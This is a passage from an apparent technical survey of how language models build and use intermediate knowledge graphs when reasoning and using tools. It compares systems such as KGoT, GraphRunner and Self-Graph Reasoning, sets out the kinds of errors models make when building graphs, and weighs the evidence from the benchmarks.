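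They tested it mainly on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to find a 360-degree YouTube video from March 2018, narrated by the actor who voiced Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, and say which number the narrator mentions just after dinosaurs first appear. The graph starts with a node for Gollum, and the model adds a link to the actor, Andy Serkis. A web search can then find videos that Serkis narrated, and a transcript tool can supply their dates. Each result is added to the graph as a new node or link, which narrows the search to one video.

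Each round of the loop runs as follows:

1. The model gives several replies on whether the graph holds enough to answer, and the majority decides.
2. If the graph needs more, the model chooses tools and runs them. It then writes a database command that inserts the results into the graph.
3. If the command fails, the software tries to repair it and asks the model for a new version, up to three times by default. After that, it discards the command and moves on.
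4. Once the majority thinks the graph is sufficient, or the rounds run out, the model answers from whatever the graph contains.

If a command is discarded, the graph may lack the right fact even though the tool found it. Later rounds may recover it, but if they don't, the model answers from an incomplete graph.

KGoT can get its answer from the graph in three ways. The model can write a query in a database language such as Cypher or a Python script, which a program then runs on the graph. The software can also paste the whole graph into the prompt for the model to read, which Besta and colleagues call *Direct Retrieval*. Using a query or script makes the answer depend more directly on the graph, but the model can still make mistakes when writing it.

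Besta and colleagues found many failed tasks in which the graph contained the required data but the query didn't extract it. Pasting the graph into the prompt worked much better in those cases, since there was no query to get wrong, but it did worse on tasks that needed several structured steps. Python scripts needed correction more often than Cypher queries because they were longer, but the model fixed them more easily, often at the first attempt.

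### How much of KGoT's success comes from the graph

On the 165 GAIA tasks whose answers are public, every version of KGoT solved more tasks than Hugging Face Agents, a strong rival system, when both used GPT-4o mini. The best single version solved nine more, and the cost per solved task was 42 to 62% lower. Without any agent, GPT-4o mini solved 17 tasks and the larger GPT-4o solved 29.

The paper's claim that KGoT solved more than twice as many tasks as Hugging Face Agents rests on a total of 71 tasks, which combines the results of all the versions of KGoT. The paper describes this as an ideal combination, and it seems to count a task as solved if any version solved it. A real system would need a way to choose the right version's answer. The reported cost reduction of more than 36 times, from $187 to about $5 for the whole set, compares GPT-4o with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. The saving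 of 42 to 62% is the better guide to what KGoT itself contributes. Most of the results also come from single runs, so chance could explain part of a nine-task lead.

Evidence that the graph itself helps is mixed. KGoT solved nearly twice as many tasks with its graph as without one. But Besta and colleagues also tested a system that kept the results of tool calls as searchable text. It solved 35 tasks, only one fewer than the version of KGoT that used the query language SPARQL, even though it couldn't call new tools to fill gaps. Both results may arise because an agent needs somewhere to keep what it finds, and searchable text can do much of what a graph does.

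KGoT answered 70.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while Wu and colleagues' method reached 43.3% with GPT-4o. Besta and colleagues mainly used a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, for KGoT. The systems differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that being able to open pages and keep searching helps a lot on such questions. On a tenth of the benchmark, KGoT scored 73.2% and Hugging Face Agents, which has similar web tools but no graph, scored 66.1%.

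Besta and colleagues also checked the graphs by hand and found that, for most solved tasks, the answer appeared in the graph. They looked for it by matching text, which shows that the right name or number was present but not that the links leading to it were correct. A wrong link could have led to a right answer, as in the example of Alice's uncle.

All these results come from models that are old by late 2026. Even then, some versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length, did better on their own than with either KGoT or Hugging Face Agents.

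### Where a tool call can go wrong

The question about Heine's grave shows how four different mistakes can each produce a different wrong answer.

| Point of failure | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or argument | The model searches for Heine's birthplace instead of the sculptor's | Düsseldorf |
| Failed or empty result | The search finds nothing, and the model falls back on Thorvaldsen | Copenhagen |
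| Reading of the output | The page says that Hasselriis lived in Rome, and the model records Rome as his birthplace | Rome |
| Query over the graph | The graph correctly holds Hasselriis's places of birth and death, but the query follows the link for his death | Frederiksberg |

None of these necessarily causes an error message. KGoT's retries help when a command breaks or returns an invalid value, but Düsseldorf is a valid value for a birthplace even if it is the wrong one. An empty search result can be detected, provided that the graph records it and the model doesn't fill the gap without marking it.

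A program can catch some wrong arguments in tool calls before anything runs. *GraphRunner* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4 plan a whole route through an existing graph. Software then checks that the system can perform every action in the plan, and that every type of node and link exists and connects as the plan says. If the plan fails, the software sends it back to GPT-4 for revision, along with the step that failed.

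The researchers compared GraphRunner with Graph-CoT, an earlier system that chooses one hop at a time and has no such check. Both systems answered 1,740 questions about graphs in five areas, including medicine and law, and the researchers sorted the failures by hand. The percentages below are theirs, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

| Type of error | Graph-CoT | GraphRunner |
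|---|---|---|
| Invented step or answer | 14.12% (246) | 7.75% (135) |
| Permitted step with the wrong meaning | 33.97% (591) | 29.85% (519) |
| Prompt too long for the model | 5.21% (91) | 1.16% (20) |

Invented steps and answers fell by almost half, but the check can't account for the whole drop. GraphRunner also plans the whole route at once and can follow several links in a single action, so GPT-4 has fewer chances to go wrong. Measuring the check's own effect would require running GraphRunner without it.

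The most common error fell much less, and one of the published failures shows why. A medical question required the link "Compound treats Disease", but GPT-4 chose "Compound palliates Disease", which means that the compound eases symptoms without curing the disease. Both links exist in the graph, so the plan passed the check, and the search then ended without an answer. In another case the plan was sound and ran correctly, but GPT-4 ignored the retrieved facts and made up an answer.

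An agent that writes its own graph could similarly check that every link name in its queries also occurs in the graph. This would catch a search for "birthplace" in a graph that uses "born in", but not a mistaken search for "died in", because the graph has that link too.

### Reading what the tool returned

Even when a tool returns the right information, the model has to turn it into triples. Kim, Yang and colleagues report in *LLMs as Knowledge Graph Refiners* that the triples language models extract from documents often do not match what the documents state. The model may also copy a fact correctly but fail to draw the next conclusion from it.

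Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, measured how well models draw such conclusions. They gave a report from a music-analysis tool to five models that can process both audio and text, and varied how many reasoning steps separated the report from the answer. The experiment involved no graph, but any tool-using agent has to draw conclusions from a tool's output.

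In one task, a piece of music changes key partway through, and the model has to say whether the new key is major or minor. The questions come in pairs, one with a major answer and one with a minor answer, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for the three open models when they had the report but not the audio.

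| Steps left to the model | What the report gives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The conclusion, such as "major" | 100% |
| 1 | The keys, such as "D major" | 57–81% |
| 2 | A chord that points to the new key | 0–26% |
| 3 | Only the notes of that chord | 0% |

Leaving a single step for the model to work out lowered scores by up to 43 points. The model only had to recognise that D major is a major key, which all three models did perfectly when asked about it on its own. They had the knowledge but didn't reliably apply it to the report. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, did far better, scoring 86% with two steps left and 82% with three. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped to 15% with two.

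Rajesh and colleagues then reversed the conclusion in the report, so that it gave "minor" where the correct answer was "major". Accuracy fell to 0% for all five models. A model given only the report has no way to detect the error, but accuracy stayed at 0% even when the models also received the audio. Relying on the tool was still reasonable, because none of the models scored above 21% on the pairs from the audio alone, which is worse than guessing.

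In a more troubling test on 60 real guitar recordings, the three open models could name the key from the audio alone in 50 to 62% of cases. When they received a wrong key label, they adopted it 33%, 63% and 100% of the time. Some of those errors must have been on recordings whose key the model could have named correctly without the tool.

These results support conflicting designs for an intermediate graph. If a tool writes only its conclusion into the graph, the model has no further step to get wrong, but it will repeat a false conclusion in its answer. A person can check a graph that holds only the raw measurements, but the model may fail to draw the conclusion from them unless a program does it.

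Making the model write out the missing step does not reliably solve the problem. Rajesh and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the open models, first state what the report showed and then answer from that statement alone, without the report. On a task about how musical phrases end, accuracy with two steps left rose from 17% to 42%. On another, about whether the opening section of a piece returns, accuracy with one step left fell from 100% to 62%, because the statement left out a score the model needed to answer.

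An intermediate graph that replaces its sources carries the same risk. It is safer to store the tool's original value next to the conclusion, with a record of the call that produced it. If the graph for Heine's grave listed Rome as the sculptor's birthplace, a reader could then open the source page for that triple and see that Hasselriis had lived in Rome but was not born there.

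## What the graph adds to ordinary step-by-step reasoning

The extra searches, model calls and training that often come with a graph can raise accuracy by themselves. To isolate the graph's contribution, researchers have to compare reasoning with a graph to text reasoning that gets the same training and help and about the same amount of computation. Few experiments come close to this, and their results conflict.

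### How Self-Graph Reasoning works

With Self-Graph Reasoning, the method of Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B writes its graph and its answer in a single reply. It learned to do this from examples that they made and used as follows:

1. GPT-4o gets a question from LogiQA's training set along with the correct answer. It writes a short graph that leads to that answer, with three to five steps and a conclusion. It does this several times, at a setting that makes its output more varied.
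2. GPT-4o merges three of these graphs into one and combines steps that mean the same thing. The merged graph must branch at least once, and every branch must lead to the conclusion.
3. Chen and colleagues keep the merged graph only if it ends in the known answer. After this and other cleaning, they had graphs for 9,869 of 12,547 questions.
4. Llama trains on these examples until it can write the graph and the answer from the question alone.

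The filter in the third step is weaker than it sounds, because both prompts already included the correct answer. GPT-4o could work backwards from that answer and write a graph that reaches it through poor reasoning.

The trained model's graphs may also be less graph-like than the name suggests. In one published example, Alice has four brothers and three sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. Llama's graph has nine nodes and eight links. The branch about the brothers is a dead end, and the other steps run in a single line to the answer, four. No step combines two earlier ones, although combining premises was a main reason for using graphs. Apart from the dead end, the graph is an ordinary chain of thought written as nodes and links. It does include an explicit step for counting Alice herself, which models often miss.

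### A baseline without reasoning

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each benchmark. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MathQA contains math word problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model trained to reason at length, did not use the method.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama with Self-Graph Reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 64.0 | 69.9 | 85.8 |
| AIW | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.0 |
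| AR-LSAT | 31.3 | 31.7 | 96.2 |
| MedQA | 63.6 | 78.8 | no result |
| MathQA | 38.1 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| Average | 43.3 | 61.0 | no result |

With the method, Gemini answered one more of the 230 AR-LSAT questions correctly. These puzzles have many interacting conditions, so an explicit structure ought to help, but Gemini already solved nearly all of them without the method.

The larger gains are hard to interpret because the baseline prompt for the untrained Llama asks only for the answer in a fixed format, whereas the prompt for Self-Graph Reasoning tells the model to think step by step. The comparison therefore includes whatever Llama gains from step-by-step reasoning alone, which is probably a lot on MathQA. The GPT-5.1 baseline in the same table also looks wrong, since it scored 39.1% on MathQA, less than half of the older GPT-4o's 81.1%.

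Chen and colleagues compare their method with chain of thought only on AIW, and they use different models for the two. Chain-of-thought prompting added 1.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while graph training added 38 points for Llama. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of training or from differences between the models. A fair test would train a second copy of Llama on the same questions with GPT-4o's reasoning in ordinary text. The paper includes no such control and no result for Llama with a chain-of-thought prompt.

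Model size also matters. With the same training, Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse on average, from 33.2% to 32.9%. It improved on MedQA and MathQA but lost seven points on LogiQA, the benchmark it had trained for. Qwen3-8B, an equally small model that reasons at length in ordinary text, appears to have scored about 80% on both LogiQA and AIW, well above the 70B model with graphs. It did slightly worse than that model on MedQA. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen these public benchmarks during its training.

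### Training on the same problems as text and as graphs

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) include the missing control in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with solutions written either as an ordinary chain of thought or as a graph. Each node in the graph holds a step in words, a list of the steps it depends on, and a label for the kind of step, such as "known", "aggregate" or "reflect".

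| Benchmark | Trained on text | Trained on graphs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 31.5% | 40.0% |

This is better evidence that the graph itself can help, but some of the gain may have other causes. A larger model translated each text solution into a graph, checked whether every step was coherent with earlier steps, and rewrote graphs that failed. If the text solutions did not go through the same checks, cleaner examples could be one cause. The labels may also help, since they prompt the model to review its work or reason backwards from the goal.

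*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and got less favourable results. For arithmetic, the graphs contain only numbers and operations, and a program computes the answer. For the two proof benchmarks, Entailment and ProofWriter, the graph shows which facts support each conclusion, and a proof counts as correct only if it matches the reference. The table averages the results over the four models. Length is in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

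| Benchmark | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, graph | Length, text | Length, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (school arithmetic) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 362 | 361 |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 195 | 578 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 250 | 759 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 487 | 491 |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 521 | 191 |

On GSM8k+, models score 9 points higher when they write graphs than when they reason in text at the same average length, but a program does the arithmetic for the graphs. Senatorov and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators so that models could not rely on remembered answers. In one problem, "+" might mean adding two numbers and then subtracting 2. A model that reasons in text has to do this unfamiliar arithmetic itself.

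On MATH, the graphs do far worse, although Liu, Ou and colleagues found a gain on problems from the same source. The most likely reason for the difference is what a node can contain. A node that holds a sentence can express almost any step in a proof, but many competition problems can't be reduced to a few additions and multiplications. Senatorov and colleagues also point out that the models had probably seen many MATH problems in training, which would favour solutions in ordinary text.

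Their paper reports that graphs can be up to six times shorter than text reasoning, but this depends on which text model is used for comparison. After *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs, Qwen3-4B used 233 tokens per iGSM problem with graphs and 1,423 with text. Only the graph model had first been trained on worked examples. A copy of Qwen3-4B trained on worked examples in text, without reinforcement learning, used 112 tokens per problem and scored 0.65, almost the same as the graph model's 0.66.

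However, rewarding a model for the shape of its graph can shorten long reasoning. Liu, Ou and colleagues rewarded their model for keeping the graph in one connected piece and for spending most of its tokens on steps that lead to the answer. With both rewards, the average solution to an AIME problem shrank from 22,500 tokens to 7,040, and accuracy rose from 43% to 47%. A program can compute these rewards just by following the graph's links, which it couldn't do with ordinary text.

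### Equal numbers of calls: Text2Model

*GraphPO* (2026) reports higher accuracy than other training methods with the same token budget, but its graph organises the model's attempts during training. The model does not write it before answering. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison for intermediate graphs. On causal questions, having the model write a graph and then answer worked better than having it write a text analysis and then answer, with two turns in both cases.

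*Text2Model* (Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda, 2026) provides another comparison with equal numbers of calls. A language model turns a written problem into code for MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints to solver software. In one problem, a firm with limited raw materials must decide how much of each product to make to maximise its revenue. The model has to state the quantities, the limits and the goal correctly, and the solver then calculates the amounts.

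In the graph variant, the model first writes a knowledge graph of the problem's parameters, variables, constraints and objective. In a second call, it writes the code from the graph and the original description. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on 110 hand-checked problems, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Calls | Programs that ran | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
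| Code straight away | 1 | 71 | 41 |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 77 | 42 |
| Graph, then code | 2 | 63 | 40 |
| Chain of thought, then grammar repair | 2 | 87 | 47 |

The graph did not beat either of the simpler prompts, even though it took an extra call. A second call helped more when the model used it to correct its own code, given the error message and MiniZinc's grammar rules. The chain-of-thought prompt had an advantage over the graph prompt because it included 15 tips on writing MiniZinc, but the prompt for writing code straight away had no such tips and did just as well as the graph.

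With the much older GPT-4, the graph raised the number of correct solutions from 19 to 28, though chain of thought reached 31 with a single call. Kadıoğlu and colleagues questioned whether the improvement justified the extra call and left the graph out of their larger tests.

The graph's design may be partly to blame. In the published graph for the raw-materials problem, the constraint is a node with its formula stored as text, and no link connects that node to the variables in the formula. This is closer to a list with headings than to a graph, and it leaves out the relations that the model has to get right in the code.

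### What a strict format costs

A graph that a program has to read also needs a strict format, and following that format can make a model reason worse. Researchers have mostly measured this effect with general formats such as JSON, which stores data in named fields, so the results apply to graphs only by analogy.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions. When the prompt asked for one of four formats, each of the six open models lost 1 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on average. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained slightly.

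Haiku's accuracy can still suffer with harder problems and a more demanding format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) asked models to fill in a long JSON form with the known values, the approach, and each step with a check. It also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems.

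| Model | Chain of thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

With chain of thought, Haiku did as well as Sonnet, but it lost 36 points with JSON. Much of this loss came from replies cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o mini's loss persisted with a limit four times as high, so the format must have interfered with its reasoning in some other way. On easy school arithmetic, JSON made little difference to any of the models. Fan also found that the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

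The papers disagree about what causes the drop in scores. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to asking for a format in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly. Using software to block any token that would break the format lowered them by 1.2 to 25.3 points, depending on the model. That test used 200 school arithmetic problems, which may have been too easy for the request alone to do harm.

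Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before putting the result into the required format, as did Fan. If the model solves the problem in text before writing a graph, though, the graph may only record a conclusion the model reached without it. A reader could still inspect the graph, but correcting a link in it might not correct the reasoning.

### Which tasks benefit

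The graph brings the clearest gains on questions that imply facts or link many entities. In Han and colleagues' tests, it helped most on family puzzles with unmentioned relatives and on MuSiQue questions that draw on several paragraphs. Sun and colleagues' causal questions, where the model must track many relations between variables, also fit this pattern.

The evidence that graphs help with distracting text is weaker. Entailment mixes relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and graph training raised the share of fully correct proofs from 4% to just 9%. iGSM and ProofWriter also contain distractors, but on those two datasets graphs did no better than text on average.

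The graph did not help when GPT-5.2 translated problems into code, and it barely helped the trained Llama on AR-LSAT. Graphs that contained only arithmetic operations seriously hurt performance on competition mathematics.

A graph also adds little when a model already solves nearly every question without writing one. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of links and asked for a path between two nodes. On an existing benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both reason at length, found a correct path 96% and 99% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

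That benchmark needs very little searching, so Rameshkumar and colleagues built harder graphs in which a model may have to look up to 800 links ahead before it can be sure of its first step. Accuracy fell abruptly as the required search got deeper, even though every link was correct and in the prompt. The models failed at searching the graph, so a better graph could not have helped. An ordinary program can find such a path quickly and without error, so letting a program search the graph should bring the larger gain on very deep problems.

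## The mistakes models make when they build a graph

When a model builds its own graph, any part of it may be wrong, including the links. The family puzzle can illustrate the main kinds of construction error. In it, Ana is Ben's mother, Ben and Carla are full siblings, and Carla is Dev's mother.

### Kinds of construction error

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing step | The graph leaves out the step that Ana is Carla's mother |
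| Wrong link | (Dev, mother of, Carla) instead of (Carla, mother of, Dev) |
| Shortcut | "Who is Ben's mother?" leads straight to "What is Ana to Dev?" |
| Wrong value | The answer to "Who is Dev's mother?" is Ana |
| Wrong evidence | The answer is Carla, but the node cites the sentence about Ana and Ben |
| Invented link | (Ana, aunt of, Dev), which no sentence supports |
| Merged entities | Ben and Dev share one node, so Ana becomes Dev's mother |
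| Split entity | "Carla" and "Ben's sister" are separate nodes, so no path connects Ana to Dev |

In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), a model asked to name the relation between Mozart and Salzburg chose "notable work" instead of "place of birth". It also reversed links between places, confusing "contains" with "part of".

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, studied class diagrams, which closely resemble entity graphs. A class diagram shows the kinds of things a program has to keep track of and how they are related. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to draw one for a movie shop that orders a movie when it isn't available. The model added a supplier and a restocking order, though the description mentions neither. In another example, it planned separate entries for a movie and for an item in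 stock but merged them in the diagram, which could then no longer record that one copy of a movie was out while another was on the shelf.

Models often split one entity into several nodes when a document is long. *Inside CORE-KG* (Meher and Domeniconi, 2025) found separate nodes for "Interstate Highway 35", "Interstate" and "I-35" in graphs of American court opinions on human smuggling. With a standard prompt, about 30% of the nodes that Llama 3.3 70B wrote were duplicates. The share was still about 20% when the system first tried to give each entity a single name. The opinions were about 2,000 words long, so a model reading a short puzzle should split fewer entities.

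One mistake can produce several wrong triples, so counting them can hide what went wrong. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) sorts differences from a gold graph into wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing triples. Under this scheme, merging Ben and Dev could count as several errors, because each of the puzzle's three triples includes Ben or Dev. Missing nodes cause a similar problem because, as *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) points out, when a connected node is missing, its links are missing too.

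### Misreading the text and miswriting the plan

Models can be quite reliable when they only have to extract facts from a text. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty, and most of those were related to the source text but not directly stated in it. Of all triples, 0.65% had no basis in the text, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning of a relation. These figures cover only the triples the model wrote, not the facts it missed.

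Rahmanian and colleagues looked for where mistakes arose in class diagrams by comparing each description with the model's reasoning and the finished diagram. In 60 runs of DeepSeek-R1, 48% of the mistakes arose when the model turned its reasoning into a diagram. For instance, the reasoning included a bank account's number and balance, but the diagram included only the balance.

For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that share was only 6%, but the published figures imply that the model still made about five mistakes per diagram, compared with seven for DeepSeek-R1. Departures from the original description rose from about two per diagram to three. The newer model was better at writing down what it had planned but apparently no better at reading the description, although 20 runs are too few to be sure.

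DeepSeek-R1 also tended to quote a sentence from the description as support for a link that the sentence didn't justify. A reader who checked only that the quotation was genuine would miss the error. In one description, a project "produces" a system. The model quoted a different sentence about the project's work and then made the system a component that could not exist without the project.

### Building a graph with less and less help

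Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test. They represent each reasoning step as a sub-question with an answer and supporting paragraphs. They gave nine models all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set, the part of the benchmark used for testing during research. The models always received the original question and a set of paragraphs, some of them irrelevant, but the other help they received varied.

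| Setting | Parts of the gold graph supplied | Parts the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | Sub-questions, answers and evidence | Links |
| Fixed steps | Sub-questions | Answers, evidence and links |
| Whole graph | None | Everything |

In the first two settings, the nodes are fixed, so F1 directly measures how well the model's links match the gold links. Node answers are also scored by F1, based on how many words they share with the gold answers.

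Scoring a whole graph is harder because the model chooses its own sub-questions. Liu and colleagues used a small language model to compare the wording of the sub-questions, and counted two as the same step if they were similar enough. *Steps recovered* is the share of gold steps that have a match in the model's graph. *Links recovered* is the share of gold links for which both ends have a match and a path connects the matches in the right direction. The path can pass through other nodes, so dividing one step into two does not lower this score.

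| Model | Links (links only) | Links (fixed steps) | Node answers (fixed steps) | Steps recovered (whole graph) | Links recovered (whole graph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.386 | 0.688 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.970 | 0.504 | 0.735 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.465 | 0.801 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.419 | 0.863 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.579 | 0.878 | 0.745 |
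| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.674 | 0.861 | 0.692 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.468 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.697 | 0.960 | 0.890 |

Most of the models connected nodes almost perfectly when given the complete nodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every link right in 98.6% of its graphs. The models differed much more when they had to build the whole graph, especially on longer questions.

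| Links recovered (whole graph) | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.780 | 0.480 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.820 | 0.638 | 0.478 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.920 | 0.882 | 0.814 |

Much of Llama's decline comes from missing steps. On four-hop questions, its graphs averaged about one node fewer than the gold graph, and a gold link can't count as recovered if either of its nodes is missing.

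The models also recovered fewer links when two lines of reasoning had to merge. On three-hop questions, Llama recovered 72% of the steps with or without a merge, but its share of links recovered fell from 52% to 37% when there was one. Qwen3-32B's share fell from 69% to 48%, while Claude's fell only from 89% to 86%.

In a smaller test on 498 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the graphs also contained reversed family relations, which were not a prominent error on MuSiQue. The kinds of mistakes in a graph therefore depend on the questions as well as the model.

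### Good links with wrong answers

With fixed steps, GPT-5 scored 0.981 on links but 0.468 on node answers, well below Llama 3.1 70B's 0.625 on node answers. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at connecting supplied nodes but scored lower on node answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can get a graph's structure right without getting its contents right.

That conclusion holds, but the scores for node answers don't reliably show which model makes more mistakes, because they measure word overlap, which penalises long answers. Suppose the gold answer is "Sam Nujoma" and the model writes "Sam Nujoma, who led Namibia until 2005". Only two of its seven words match, so precision is 2/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.44, even though the answer is correct.

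Liu and colleagues also used software to label the errors in each graph, and the models rank differently by those labels. The categories that involve a wrong answer add up to about 1,040 graphs for GPT-5, 1,120 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1,190 for Qwen3-32B and 1,460 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B therefore made such mistakes in fewer graphs, despite their lower word-overlap scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are better evidence for the general point. It scored 0.991 on links, but by the same count about 770 of its 2,417 graphs, almost a third, had at least one wrong answer. Someone who checked only whether the steps connected sensibly would have approved nearly all of them.

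### How the most common error changes

The table shows the most common error for four of the models, with the share of graphs that had it.

| Model | Links only | Fixed steps | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No link to the final question, 46.5% | Wrong answer and evidence, 40.7% | Too few steps, 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Shortcut, 19.2% | Wrong answer and evidence, 23.7% | Too few steps, 34.7% |
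| GPT-5 | Shortcut, 2.8% | Wrong answer and evidence, 24.2% | Wrong links between steps, 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shortcut, 1.3% | Wrong answer and evidence, 18.6% | Wrong evidence, 18.7% |

As the models received less help, their most common error moved from the links to the contents of the nodes, and then to how they divided the question into steps. When writing whole graphs, every model except Claude, eight of the nine, most often wrote too few steps or connected them wrongly.

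The design of the test explains part of this pattern. A model that writes only links can make mistakes only in the links. The labels for whole graphs also have no separate category for a wrong node answer, so that error can't show up as the most common one. The change in Claude's results between the first two settings is more informative. The share of its graphs with no errors fell from 98.6% to 49.4% when it had to supply the answers and evidence itself.

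Llama's shortcuts are surprising because the prompt told models not to link a step directly to the final question if that step mattered only through another one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* that paths a model follows often during training collapse into direct links. This might explain why a model skips steps when it writes a graph, but their theory is about connections learned in training, not links the model writes down. When Liu and colleagues used Llama's faulty links to calculate final answers in the second stage of their study, the answers became less accurate.

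### Copying the shape of the example

Qwen3-8B's link score was 0.970 with fixed steps but 0.809 with links only, even though it had more help in the second case. An example in the prompt caused the lower score.

Liu and colleagues included a small example graph in their prompt to show the output format. Its only link went from the first step to the second, leaving the final question unconnected. They warned models not to copy this pattern, but 47% of the graphs from both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were disconnected.

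Liu and colleagues then tried an example with placeholder names and a link to the final question. The share of disconnected graphs fell to 1% for Qwen and 4% for Llama, and their link scores rose to 0.909 and 0.920. With an example that showed only the format of a link, more than a quarter of both models' graphs were still disconnected, and 27% of Llama's outputs broke the required format.

Once the better example led Qwen3-8B to connect its steps to the final question, the share of its graphs with shortcuts rose from 6% to 15%.

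Larger models copied less. Qwen3-32B's results hardly changed with the new example, but Llama 3.1 70B got every link right in 87% of graphs, up from 78%. The main results in the links-only setting come from the original example, so they understate how well some of the models connect steps. The safest example for such a prompt seems to be a small but complete graph in which every step leads to the final question.

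### Inventing links when the graph is in the prompt

Models also misread correct graphs written by people. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave reasoning models a puzzle about eight party guests. Each guest had to wear one of four shirt colours, and no two friends could wear the same colour. The prompt listed every friendship. Another version presented the same problem as colouring the numbered nodes of a graph.

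The most common mistake was to declare a solvable puzzle impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' reasoning and explanations for friendships or links that weren't in the prompt. In the numbered version, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and in 33 of those cases it had invented links that would have made the puzzle impossible. Grok 3 Mini on its low reasoning setting did this in only 17 of 143 cases, so most of its errors must have had other causes.

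Models most often invented a link between the last two nodes, or a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people in alphabetical order. Heyman and Zylberberg then built solvable puzzles that lacked this link and would become unsolvable if it were added. Error rates rose for almost every model. Because they designed these puzzles to trigger the mistake, the rates don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. But the increase is good evidence that the invented links cause wrong answers rather than merely appearing alongside them.

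On much larger graphs, models also overlook links. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path between two nodes. The model had missed a link partway along the correct path in 15 of them and had invented a link in only two. In 20 other attempts, the model gave a wrong path. It had invented a link in 16 of these and missed one partway along the path in 13.

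Which error turns up depends largely on the type of wrong answer. A missed link can hide a path that exists, and an invented friendship can make a solvable puzzle look impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for missed links, so we can't tell from the two studies which error is more common overall. But Rameshkumar and colleagues found that reasoning models invented links much less often than ordinary models, some of which invented them in more than half of their attempts at certain graph sizes.

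A model could write a correct intermediate graph and then make the same mistakes when it reads the graph back, so checking the graph would not reveal them.

### When more than one graph is right

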